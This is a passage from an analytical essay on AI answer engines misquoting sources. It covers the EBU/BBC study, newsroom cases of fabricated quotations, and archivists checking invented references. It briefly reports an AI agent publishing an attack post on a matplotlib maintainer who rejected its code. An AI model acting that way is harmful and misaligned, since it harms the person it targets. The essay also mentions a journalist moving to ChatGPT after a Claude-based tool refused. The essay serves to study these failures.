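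The guide also covers direct quotations that appear without quotation marks. Perplexity mixed quotations and paraphrases without marking which was which, and the American broadcaster NPR commented that this could count as plagiarism. Someone looking for quotation errors wouldn't start with these passages, because they would see no quotation to check.

### The EBU and BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to each engine. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The engines answered between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and journalists at the broadcasters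 rated the answers without knowing which engine had written each one. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Of the 2,709 answers rated, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably. It had a significant sourcing issue in 72 percent of its answers and gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent. The other three engines together had significant sourcing issues in 18 percent of their answers.

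Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 of the answers. The journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They found significant problems in 12 percent of these answers and lesser ones in another 28 percent.

| Engine | Answers with quotations | Significant problem | Lesser problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
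| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% |

In the remaining answers, the journalists could not tell. This happened most often with Gemini (10 percent), perhaps because so many of its answers had no link to check. The gap between Copilot and Gemini is much too large to be due to chance. Copilot also wrote the shortest answers and quoted people least often, so it may have had fewer opportunities to make mistakes in each answer.

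These figures are shares of answers, and an answer can contain several quotations. If every answer had three, and errors occurred independently, a 12 percent failure rate for answers would mean that about 4 percent of quotations were seriously wrong, since $1 - 0.96^3 \approx 0.12$. The EBU does not report the number of quotations, so the failure rate for single quotations is unknown.

Newspapers are only a rough comparison, because a reporter has to turn speech into text, often from notes, while an answer engine only has to copy text already on a page. People cited in the newspaper stories that Porlezza and colleagues studied reported a misquotation in more than a fifth of the stories, compared with 12 percent for the engines. The EBU's journalists compared each quotation with the source cited for it, so an engine that faithfully copied a newspaper's misquotation would have passed. The engines'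 own errors are therefore in addition to any they copy from the press.

### Trudeau's "trade war"

Radio-Canada, the French-language service of Canada's public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT answered that Justin Trudeau, then the prime minister, had called the American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Radio-Canada's journalist objected that Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and suspected that the error came from news reports that Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war.

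The suspicion seems right, although the journalist's version also needs correcting. CTV News' *This is a very dumb thing to do* reproduces the English text of Trudeau's speech of 4 March 2025. He began by accusing the United States of launching a trade war. Much later, addressing Trump by his first name, he said that he did not usually agree with the *Wall Street Journal* but that it had a point: "this is a very dumb thing to do". He said "dumb", and "stupid" probably came from translation, since Radio-Canada works in French and the EBU published its report in English.

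News editors joined the two parts of the speech the same day. The Canadian Press' *Trudeau says the U.S. launched a 'very dumb' trade war* (2025) did so in its headline but gave his actual words in the second paragraph. Another version from the agency, *Trudeau says the U.S. has launched a trade war* (2025), kept the remark and the trade war apart. PBS's *Trudeau slams Trump for starting very dumb trade war with Canada* also combined them in its headline, but its story included the full sentence. The *Wall Street Journal* may have suggested the combination. In late January it had warned of "the dumbest trade war in history", according to ABS-CBN's *Trudeau tells Trump that tariffs are 'very dumb,' says Canada striking back*.

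The headlines were defensible because they put only "very dumb" in quotation marks. ChatGPT put the closing mark after "trade war", so it attributed the headline writers' phrase to Trudeau as well. Someone who searched for "very dumb trade war" would find headlines from reputable news organisations that seemed to confirm the quotation, and would have to read the stories to learn that it was wrong.

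How much harm this does is debatable. Trudeau did call the tariffs dumb and did describe them as a trade war. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would get roughly the right idea of his position, but a journalist who copied the phrase would misquote the speech.

### The Birmingham strike

The BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, and the answer contained three bad quotations. That answer does not count towards the 12 percent, because the question was one of the extras that broadcasters could add to the common 30.

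One quotation was real but altered. Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the trade union Unite, had told the BBC that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It kept the figure but replaced almost every other important word with a near-synonym. "Drastic" is milder than "savage", and "compensation" suggests a payment, whereas "mitigation" could also mean a transfer to a job at the same grade.

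Perplexity appears to have invented the other two quotations. It quoted Unite as calling the changes an "assault on wages and working conditions" and a council spokesperson as saying that the council had "taken measures to support" the affected employees. Neither quotation was in the BBC articles that Perplexity cited, and the BBC's journalists could not find them anywhere else. Both sound like something a union or a council would say, so a reader would have no reason to doubt them. The council's supposed statement and Graham's altered one both appeared under the heading "Key Quotes".

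These errors would be among the easiest in the study to prevent. A program could compare everything in quotation marks with the text of the cited page and remove the marks wherever the two differed. This check would have caught all three quotations here, but not the misattribution to Zelensky, where the wording matched the page but the name did not.

### A chain of sources that ends at a paywall

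Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, referring to a gesture he made at a rally for Trump's inauguration. Gemini answered that, according to Radio France, he allegedly had, and quoted a segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" without mentioning that it is satire. The link beside the quotation led to a video from the British newspaper the *Telegraph*, and the video contained none of the information in the answer.

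Gemini also changed the words. Radio France's transcript reads "Très explicite, c'était pas un « coucou nazi »", in which *coucou* is a casual hello. Gemini put the sentence in the present tense and added "non, non" at the end. The EBU's English report translates *coucou* as "hello" in one place and "salute" in another, and "salute" turns the joke into something close to a denial. Even with the wording corrected, Gemini would still have used a comedian's line as evidence in a serious answer.

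The answer also included the claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacist, antisemitic and conspiracy-minded communities. It named a Wikipedia page as the source but did not link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article that is behind a paywall. The EBU calls this a dead end, but a researcher with a paid subscription could continue checking. A reader can find the Wikipedia page with a short search. The *Telegraph* link is a worse problem than the missing link or the paywall because it leads readers away from the source.

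Most readers would stop much earlier. Journalists told the EBU that checking every claim in one answer could take several hours. Checking a single quotation takes a minute or two if the link leads to the right page, but in this example it did not.

### Whether the engines had improved

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the two rounds using BBC data alone. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237. If each answer were an independent draw, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop would run from about 6 to 22 percentage points. But the answers were not independent, because all four engines answered each question and a hard question could cause problems in several answers. The first figure is based on only about 90 questions and the second on about 60. If the four engines had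 always passed or failed together, the interval would run from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 30. The correct interval is somewhere between these two, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

The two rounds also differed in method. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 and free versions in 2025, which would tend to hide progress. But the EBU had to settle its questions further in advance, so the second round probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which engines handle badly. That would exaggerate progress. Nobody can tell from the published data which effect was larger.

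Better links were the most useful change for tracing answers to their sources. In the first round, 25 BBC answers had no link to a specific page; in the second, only one did. Accuracy improved less. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, a change that chance could explain, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

The comparison has no figure for quotations. Nieman Lab reported that in the first round, 13 percent of the quotations that engines attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The later figure of 12 percent counts answers that contain quotations, not individual quotations, so the two can't be compared directly. If answers often included more than one quotation, accuracy could have improved considerably even though the figures are close.

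### How far to trust the figures

The broadcasters were judging how other companies' products used their own work, and they have an interest in the result. They compete with answer engines for readers, the EBU is pressing regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, acknowledged the problem in the first round's report, Elliott's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025). He suggested that an independent regulator or research institute might be better placed to run regular evaluations.

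Differences in evaluators' judgment matter less for the quotation results than for the headline figure of 45 percent. Whether an answer has enough context is a matter of taste, but evaluators can check whether a quotation matches the original word for word, even if they may differ on how serious a change is. The results by broadcaster fit this. The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 percent. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance would produce a much smaller range, so either the engines did much worse in some languages or some newsrooms were much stricter. The share with significant quotation problems ranged from 2 to 25 percent, but broadcasters had only about 46 answers with quotations on average, so chance could produce most of that range.

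Project teams rechecked the significant issues that journalists had reported, which would have removed some false alarms, but they did not systematically recheck the answers that had passed. If the journalists overlooked errors, the published error rates are too low.

The opening request for the broadcaster's own sources is a bigger problem for the sourcing results. Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to Radio France", but linked to another outlet or gave no link. Journalists noted such attributions in 54 percent of its answers, against at most 4 percent for any other engine. The EBU suggests that the request may have caused them. Without it, Gemini might have credited broadcasters falsely less often, so its 72 percent figure may not describe ordinary use. The request may also have affected which passages the engines quoted. In 87 of the 128 answers with significant quotation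 problems, at least one problem involved the broadcaster's own material.

Some features of the test helped the engines. Broadcasters that normally block the engines' crawlers lifted the blocks while the engines produced their answers. The participating broadcasters also chose questions that most of them had published something about, and did not try to provoke mistakes.

The results are also old. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time, and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash. By the time the report came out, OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5, and several generations of models have followed. The study shows that popular engines misquoted people fairly often in mid-2025, but not how often today's engines do.

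### Evidence since October 2025

The EBU (2025) said in its press release about the study that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No new round seems to have followed in 2026. The EBU took its complaints to a side event at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, and the figures in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still dated from October 2025.

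Detailed public replies from the four companies are hard to find. The EBU and two publishers' associations started a campaign demanding that AI systems stop distorting news. In FIPP's announcement, *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, EBU director of news Liz Corbin complained that the AI industry was not making reliability a priority.

Newer tests have looked at other kinds of error. NPR, which took part in the EBU study, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*,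 Jordaan (2026) described audits in which chatbots got the facts right but handled context and judgement badly, in ways that could lend credibility to conspiracy theories.

Neither article gives a misquotation rate. If quotations have followed the same pattern, today's engines would invent fewer of them. More of the remaining errors would be like the Radio France joke, where a checker who finds the exact words still has to find out what kind of programme they came from.

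## How invented quotations passed professional checks

An invented quotation in a chatbot's answer misleads whoever asked the question. If nobody removes it before publication, it can mislead thousands of people, and later writers can cite it. The argument's third premise is that editors and publishers often fail to remove it. Three cases from the first half of 2026 left enough of a public record to show where the checks failed: an article on the technology site Ars Technica, a news story in the *New York Times* and a book about truth.

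### Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February he declined a code change from an account he took to be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The account published a post attacking him, and he wrote about what happened on his blog. On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica ran a story about it that credited several quotations to the blog. In one, Shambaugh supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". The blog contains no such sentence, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

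Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took the blame in a statement that appears in full in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had COVID and was working from bed, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract verbatim passages with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh in his notes. He then quoted the paraphrase as Shambaugh's words without checking it against the blog post, which was only a couple of pages long. His co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted him to have the words right.

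Shambaugh had suspected, OSNews reported, that ChatGPT made up the quotations because it could not open his blog, which blocks AI programs. In Edwards's account, the model had the whole text and still produced sentences that weren't in it. That is more worrying, because it would mean that supplying the document does not prevent invented quotations. Edwards's account is probably the better evidence because he was using the tools himself, though he was feverish at the time.

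Shambaugh pointed out the false quotations in a comment under the article, and other readers also noticed them. 404 Media reported that the article came down later on Friday, the day it was published, and its reporter found a dead link before the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a retraction note on Sunday. Edwards also recalled asking his boss that Friday to pull the story. The quotations were therefore probably online for a few hours, although TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days after publication. Readers waited two days for an explanation, and Ars Technica later fired Edwards.

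### The New York Times

On 14 April the *Times* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority in parliament. The article, by the paper's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, on members of his party who had joined Carney's Liberals. "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", the quotation began, they should resign that night and run in by-elections. The article attributed the remark to a speech in March.

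The next day, a reader named Iris replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky after looking up Poilievre's March speeches and not finding the line. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication, and a spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly. Cyca (2026) gives the fullest account in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The quotation also ran in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

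The spokesperson told Cyca that Stevis-Gridneff had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool, which the *Times* declined to name, returned links to a video of a speech along with what looked like transcribed quotations from it. One of these was the tool's own summary, an error that watching the video would have revealed.

The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". He did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech, according to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces. ChatGPT's version of Trudeau on the trade war kept the gist of his views, but the invented Poilievre quotation also changed the substance. In it he tells politicians to resign, while in the real speech he proposes a new power for voters.

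### The Future of Truth

In May 2026, the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on what people believe. Five days later, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *Times*, asked him for the source of a remark the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two days after that, the story was on the paper's front page. The *Miami Herald* reprinted it under the headline "Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up".

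The *Times* had contacted people quoted in the book. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, said she "never said that". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two passages credited to one of her books weren't in it. Meredith Broussard recognised her words, but they came from a radio interview, not the book that Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre accepted the first half of a quotation but said the second half was not verbatim. A checker who searched for the first half could easily have trusted the whole quotation.

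Rosenbaum later said that 26 quotations had failed scrutiny. The show notes for a podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), give the number fabricated by AI as about 20, perhaps because some of the 26 were real quotations attributed to the wrong source.

Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* how invented quotations survived five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. People caught its obvious early mistakes, such as broken links, false identification numbers for papers and quotations with no source. Some errors that "read cleanly" got through. He adds that AI also altered some quotations while he was editing.

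This is partly true by definition, because surviving errors are always the ones nobody caught. It also assumes that the checkers judged quotations by how they sounded. A polished sentence would not fool a checker who looked for it in Barrett's book. The words attributed to her also sounded wrong to an expert. They implied that emotions are partly reactions to truth, but Barrett told the *Times* that emotions are not reactions and that she tends to avoid the concept of truth.

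Rosenbaum also knew that the tools invented quotations. He would give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotes and get some that weren't in it, according to Lasica's *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*. For his essay about the affair, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply in quotation marks, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI", although a reply generated by the model is not a statement by the company.

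### Search tools and writing tools

| | Ars Technica | *New York Times* | *The Future of Truth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | ChatGPT, after a Claude-based tool refused | Unnamed AI tool | ChatGPT and Claude |
| Task | Extracting quotations from a supplied text | Finding recent remarks | Research, summaries and editing |
| Missing check | Comparing the notes with the blog | Watching the linked video | Comparing quotations with the works cited |
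| Who found the error | The person quoted, and readers | A reader | A reporter at another organisation |
| Time until removal or exposure | Probably hours | 17 days | One week |

Only the *Times* case clearly involves an answer engine. Edwards already had the document he needed, and Rosenbaum used AI for so many tasks that it is hard to tell where each bad quotation came from.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of AI mistakes in the news media kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette, includes two more cases that fit the Ars Technica pattern. In one, a tool was supposed to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier story for an article in the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, but the earlier story was missing from the input, so the tool made up its results. In the other, Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, had ChatGPT, Perplexity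 and Gemini summarise reports for his blog, then quoted people from the summaries. The journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of the 53 posts.

Vandermeersch attributed remarks to eight people in a special issue of CJR, but the issue contained none of those remarks. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted disagrees, saying there was nothing to paraphrase.

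An AI tool used only to polish a draft can also add outside material. Alex Preston, a freelance critic, used AI on a book review he had written for the *Times*, and it inserted language from a *Guardian* review of the same book. A reader spotted the overlap, which Preston had missed.

Quotations found through AI search take more work to check than those an AI extracts from a document. The person searching hasn't yet seen the original and has to get hold of it, which may mean sitting through a speech. Someone who asks for extracts already has the document, and ordinary software could compare the two texts in seconds. These cases give only limited support to an argument about answer engines in particular, because most of them could have happened even if nobody had ever used AI to search the web.

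### What the editors could see

Outsiders could be expected to find the errors, because a false quotation that an editor removes before publication never becomes a public case, and a published story has far more readers than it had editors. How they found the errors is more informative. Shambaugh knew what he had written. Mullin asked for a source, and his newspaper contacted the people quoted. Iris could search because the article named a month, much as the date in *Bartlett's* had let Shapiro identify which Voltaire letter to read.

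An editor without a separate fact-checker usually takes the reporter's word that a quotation came from a recording or a document. Orland did so at Ars Technica. This was reasonable when a reporter's notes contained only words the reporter had heard or read. The *Times* has not described what its editors did. Its policy requires them to review work that involves generative AI, but its correction mentions only the reporter, who "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". The editors most likely assumed that Stevis-Gridneff had heard the speech.

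The numbers for Rosenbaum's book point the same way. Harbinger's notes mention some 30 people who worked on it. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of catching any given false quotation, independently of the others. The share that all of them would miss is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

If each person had a 10 percent chance of catching each false quotation, the manuscript would have needed about 470 of them for 20 to survive. Rosenbaum says the whole book has only a little over 400 citations, so the real chance must have been much lower. Proofreaders and designers have other jobs to do, and even people who questioned the citations may have been checking only that a source existed, and Barrett's book does exist. More readers of this kind would have helped very little.

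### Careless people or risky tools

The simplest explanation is that individuals broke rules they knew. Edwards called his conduct "a terrible judgement call", Fisher said the incident appeared to be isolated, and both Rosenbaum and Vandermeersch accepted responsibility. Techdirt described the Ars Technica case as "very ordinary human decisions and errors" combined with automation. A sick reporter in a hurry can also make mistakes when working from handwritten notes.

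Others disagree, arguing that the tools make this mistake likely. OSNews argued that doing research with a program that invents things risks contaminating all the work that follows. Cyca said copying AI-generated quotations is a different kind of error from mishearing someone.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence, gives this view some support. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. The volunteers with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that the bias affects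 experts as well as beginners, can affect teams, and can't be eliminated by training or instructions. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention.

Much like the volunteers, Edwards and Stevis-Gridneff had sound evidence available but relied on the machine's version. However, neither of these works studied journalists, and haste could also explain the behaviour. To separate the two explanations, a newsroom would have to compare how often its reporters misquote people with and without the tools.

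A case at the *Sacramento Bee* is closer to a test of whether review catches errors. The paper's owner, McClatchy, has a tool that rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences. In April, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the tool mixed up the experiences of different women in an article about sexual assault allegations. The reporters who wrote the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, although they knew the material better than any outside editor could. CJR suggests that the tool added work, because reporters now had to check its copy for errors they would never have made. A McClatchy executive disputed CJR's account, saying that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor later changed a line because its attribution was unclear.

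The two explanations are compatible. Illness and haste may explain why Edwards skipped a check that day, but not why the quotations were invented rather than miscopied. A tired reporter copying from a blog by hand may drop a word or merge two sentences, but he is very unlikely to write a new sentence in the blogger's voice and believe he has copied it.

### Whether the cases show a decline

Press Gazette's list had 33 entries by mid-October 2026, most of them from that year. They include fake authors, stray chatbot replies and a manipulated photograph. Only four, the Ars Technica, *Times*, *Berlingske* and Vandermeersch cases, involve journalists working under their own names whose AI tools invented or altered a real person's words. All four came to light between February and May 2026.

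A cluster like that looks like a trend, but the number of known cases depends on three things:

$$K = N \times r \times d$$

The number of known cases depends on how many AI-assisted articles are published, what share of them contain an invented quotation, and what share of those somebody catches and reports. Four known cases could mean eight articles with invented quotations if half are caught and reported, or 400 if one in a hundred is. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted articles there are, and the share caught has probably changed, since readers who have heard of one case may start checking for others. If the number of AI-assisted articles grew quickly enough, the number of known cases would rise even while the tools became more accurate.

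The length of the list depends heavily on who is looking for cases. Tobitt's April version had 12 entries. The October version has 18 for the same period because Press Gazette had added older cases, including the Ars Technica one, which was already about two months old in April. Neither version has an entry dated 2024, more likely because cases were missed than because there were none.

Better evidence comes from the few occasions when someone checked a complete set of work. The technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 stories written with its own AI tool, or 53 percent, after a complaint about one of them in January 2023. Van den Bos's count for Vandermeersch comes to 28 percent of posts. These rates are high, but a suspicion prompted each audit, and CNET's corrections covered errors of every kind, only a "small number" of them substantial. By contrast, Fisher reported no further problems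 in Ars Technica's "recent work", and the *Times* found none in Preston's earlier reviews.

Editors also missed invented material long before chatbots. Cyca recalls Stephen Glass, who fabricated stories at *The New Republic* in the late 1990s, and Jayson Blair, who left the *Times* in 2003 after regularly inventing details. They exploited the same trust between writer and editor, but they did so deliberately, whereas Edwards seems to have believed that his quotations were real. Few reporters are willing to fabricate, but almost any of them could use a false quotation by mistake when in a hurry, so accidental invention could plausibly become much more common than the deliberate kind. The known cases are too few and too haphazardly collected to show that this has happened, but they do show that experienced editors at well-resourced organisations can miss these errors.

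Cyca fears that the profession now treats fabrication more lightly, at least when a senior person is responsible. The *Times* dropped Preston, a freelancer, but announced no penalty for its bureau chief. But Ars Technica fired a senior staff reporter, *Berlingske* suspended the journalist responsible, and Vandermeersch, a former chief executive at the publisher Mediahuis, at least temporarily lost his post as a fellow there.

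### New rules on quotations

Most newsrooms with an AI policy ban generative AI for writing and image creation, according to a guide in CJR. A ban on writing doesn't cover these errors, because people wrote both the Ars Technica article and, as far as is known, the *Times* one, and the false quotations came in during research. Ars Technica's rule at the time prohibited publishing unlabelled AI-generated material. Fisher said the article had broken this rule, but OSNews pointed out that the rule did not mention using AI for research or to summarise sources.

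The site has since closed that gap. Its new guidelines, which Tobitt quotes, require reporters to work directly from interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents when they attribute anything to a named source. They forbid using AI to "generate, extract, or summarise material that is then attributed to a named source", a ban that covers paraphrases as well as quotations. Edwards's original plan to have a tool list verbatim passages would now break the rule even if every passage were accurate. A reporter could apparently still ask an answer engine where to find a speech and then watch it.

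The *Times* sent its freelancers a reminder of its AI policy on 12 May, less than two weeks after the Poilievre correction. It told CJR that the message was unrelated to recent events. Pugliese published the text in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. It bars freelancers from submitting anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, but as a policy for freelancers it would not have applied to a bureau chief. Freelancers also may not put material for their *Times* work into AI tools, so they apparently couldn't use one to compare a finished draft with its sources, the kind of check that Baethge and Jergas recommend for medical references.

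*Berlingske* already had rules that banned AI from producing articles and required a journalist to process whatever the tools returned. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said that his staff had followed neither rule.

In Harbinger's notes, Rosenbaum himself advises clicking every link and confirming that the exact words appear on the page. That would have caught the Ars Technica quotations in minutes. Checking a quotation against a video of a speech would have taken longer, and checking one against Barrett's book requires opening or searching the book. Broussard's quotation would have failed the test even though she said it, and the checker would have had to find the radio interview or ask her. For his revised edition, Rosenbaum texted Swisher to confirm her words.

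## Historians, archives and references to documents that do not exist

Rosenbaum could text Swisher to confirm a quotation, but a historian can't ask a letter-writer who died in 1850, and the only copy of the letter may be in one folder in one building. When a chatbot invents such a letter, or invents the contents of a real one, archivists and librarians do much of the checking. Their experience bears on the argument's fourth premise, that catching AI errors falls on people whose capacity is not growing. It is also very hard for them to prove that a unique document doesn't exist, a problem newsrooms seldom have.

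### How an archival reference works

A reference to an unpublished document gives its physical location. An invented example is "Mary Ellis to Thomas Ward, 12 March 1843, box 14, folder 6, Ward Family Papers, Marlow County Archives". Marlow County Archives is the repository, the institution that holds the letter. The Ward Family Papers are the collection, records that usually came from one person, family or organisation. The box and folder numbers narrow the search to perhaps a few dozen sheets, and the names and date identify the letter among them.

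Books are easier to check. A published book normally exists in many copies, which many libraries catalogue separately, so a reference to a title that appears in none of their catalogues is probably fabricated. Ellis's letter would be in only one catalogue, which probably wouldn't mention her. Hindi (2026) explains in *As AI changes archivists’ work, U-M is helping guide the future* that archivists often describe collections by the box or folder because they lack the time to list every item, and that most material is not digitised. A researcher may find a listing for a box of correspondence covering ten years and not know whether it holds letters, photographs or telegrams until someone opens it.

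The entry for folder 6 might therefore read only "Correspondence, 1840–1850". Even if Ellis's letter were real, one would not expect it to have its own entry. Finding the folder in the catalogue also does little to prove that the letter exists, because a chatbot can easily cite a real repository and collection for a letter nobody wrote.

### Requests for records that nobody can find

In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned people who use its archives that chatbots make up references. The ICRC's *Important notice* mentions invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two such inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

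The notice also assures readers that a failed search does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. The ICRC has good reason to worry about that suspicion, since it holds records of wartime detention and someone with a precise but invented catalogue number might well think the file was being kept from them. The notice overstates the problem when it says that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Some models now decline a large share of the questions they can't answer, as the results for Gemini 4 showed.

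Vergano also reports that staff at the Library of Virginia estimated that ChatGPT had generated 15 percent of the reference questions they received by email, according to Sarah Falls, the library's chief of researcher engagement. People also use ChatGPT to write emails about real documents, and Falls said only that some of the AI-generated questions contained fabricated references, to both published works and unique documents. If half did, fabricated references would appear in 7.5 percent of all emailed questions.

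A proper count from 2026 is hard to find. McQuirter (2026), in *AI for Archival Research?*, reports a "sharp increase" in AI-assisted questions and requests at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, where he is the reference archivist, but gives no figure. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, conclude that library staff are spending more of their time verifying and correcting plausible but wrong information. Their data were 19 comments from Reddit threads that the researchers started themselves in April 2026, and people with a story to tell about AI are the most likely to answer such threads. *Archivists in the Loop* (Courtney, Farrell and Johnston, 2026) summarises a two-day meeting in Ann Arbor in June, where thirty archivists, scholars and technologists discussed AI and archival reference work. The meeting shows that the profession takes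 the problem seriously, but not how large the problem is.

A useful count would also need a figure from before chatbots, since people already miscopied box numbers and archives already lost material. The closest thing to a baseline is what Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University Libraries, recalls in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026). She says that before ChatGPT she could be "relatively certain" that a citation someone sent her referred to something real, even if it was hard to get. She adds that invented citations have become harder to spot.

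Archives have limited capacity even without having to check invented references. Falls expects to tell users that the Library of Virginia must cap the time it spends verifying information. The ICRC's *Safeguarding archives* announced that from January 2026 staff would no longer give personal support with one of its platforms, and that the audiovisual archive could not answer individual requests until further notice. The notice attributes the audiovisual change to restructuring, so AI did not cause it, but fewer people are left to deal with invented references.

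### Looking for a letter that may never have existed

Suppose someone emails Marlow County Archives and asks for a scan of Ellis's letter. An archivist who took the request seriously might go through these steps:

1. Ask where the reference came from. A footnote leads to an author who presumably saw the letter and may have a photograph of it. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to say if a source came from AI.
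2. Compare the reference with the archive's own numbering. If the Ward papers fill only nine boxes, then "box 14" is wrong, but it could be a typing error or a number from before someone rearranged the collection. The ICRC advises looking into the "administrative history" of a reference for this reason.
3. Read the finding aid, the archive's inventory of the collection, and look for books and articles that cite the same papers.
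4. Consider where a real letter could be without showing up. McQuirter notes that chatbots direct people to new acquisitions that Hagley's staff have not yet processed, as well as to items that don't exist. The letter could belong to another institution. It could also be out for scanning, since the ICRC's *Digitization of archives* warns that staff may have withdrawn requested files from public access.
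5. Open folder 6, and then the folders on either side in case a reader put the letter back in the wrong place.
6. Tell the researcher which places the search covered and that the letter was in none of them.

The most a searcher can do is show that a document isn't where it should be. Marcyk says she answers requests for articles she can't find with "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it", and then explains that it isn't there. For a journal article, that is nearly conclusive, because the journal's table of contents would list it. With archives, Falls told Vergano, "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

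A little probability shows how much harder. Let $p$ be the chance that a reference is genuine before anyone looks, and $d$ the chance that the search would find the item if it existed. After a failed search, the chance that the item exists is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a search finds 98 percent of real books but only 60 percent of real letters. Suppose also that 95 percent of references in scholarly footnotes are genuine, compared with 30 percent of references from a chatbot. These numbers are made up, but any similar numbers would show the same pattern.

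| Source of the reference | Chance that it is genuine before the search | After a failed search for a book | After a failed search for a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly footnote | 95% | 28% | 88% |
| Chatbot | 30% | 1% | 15% |

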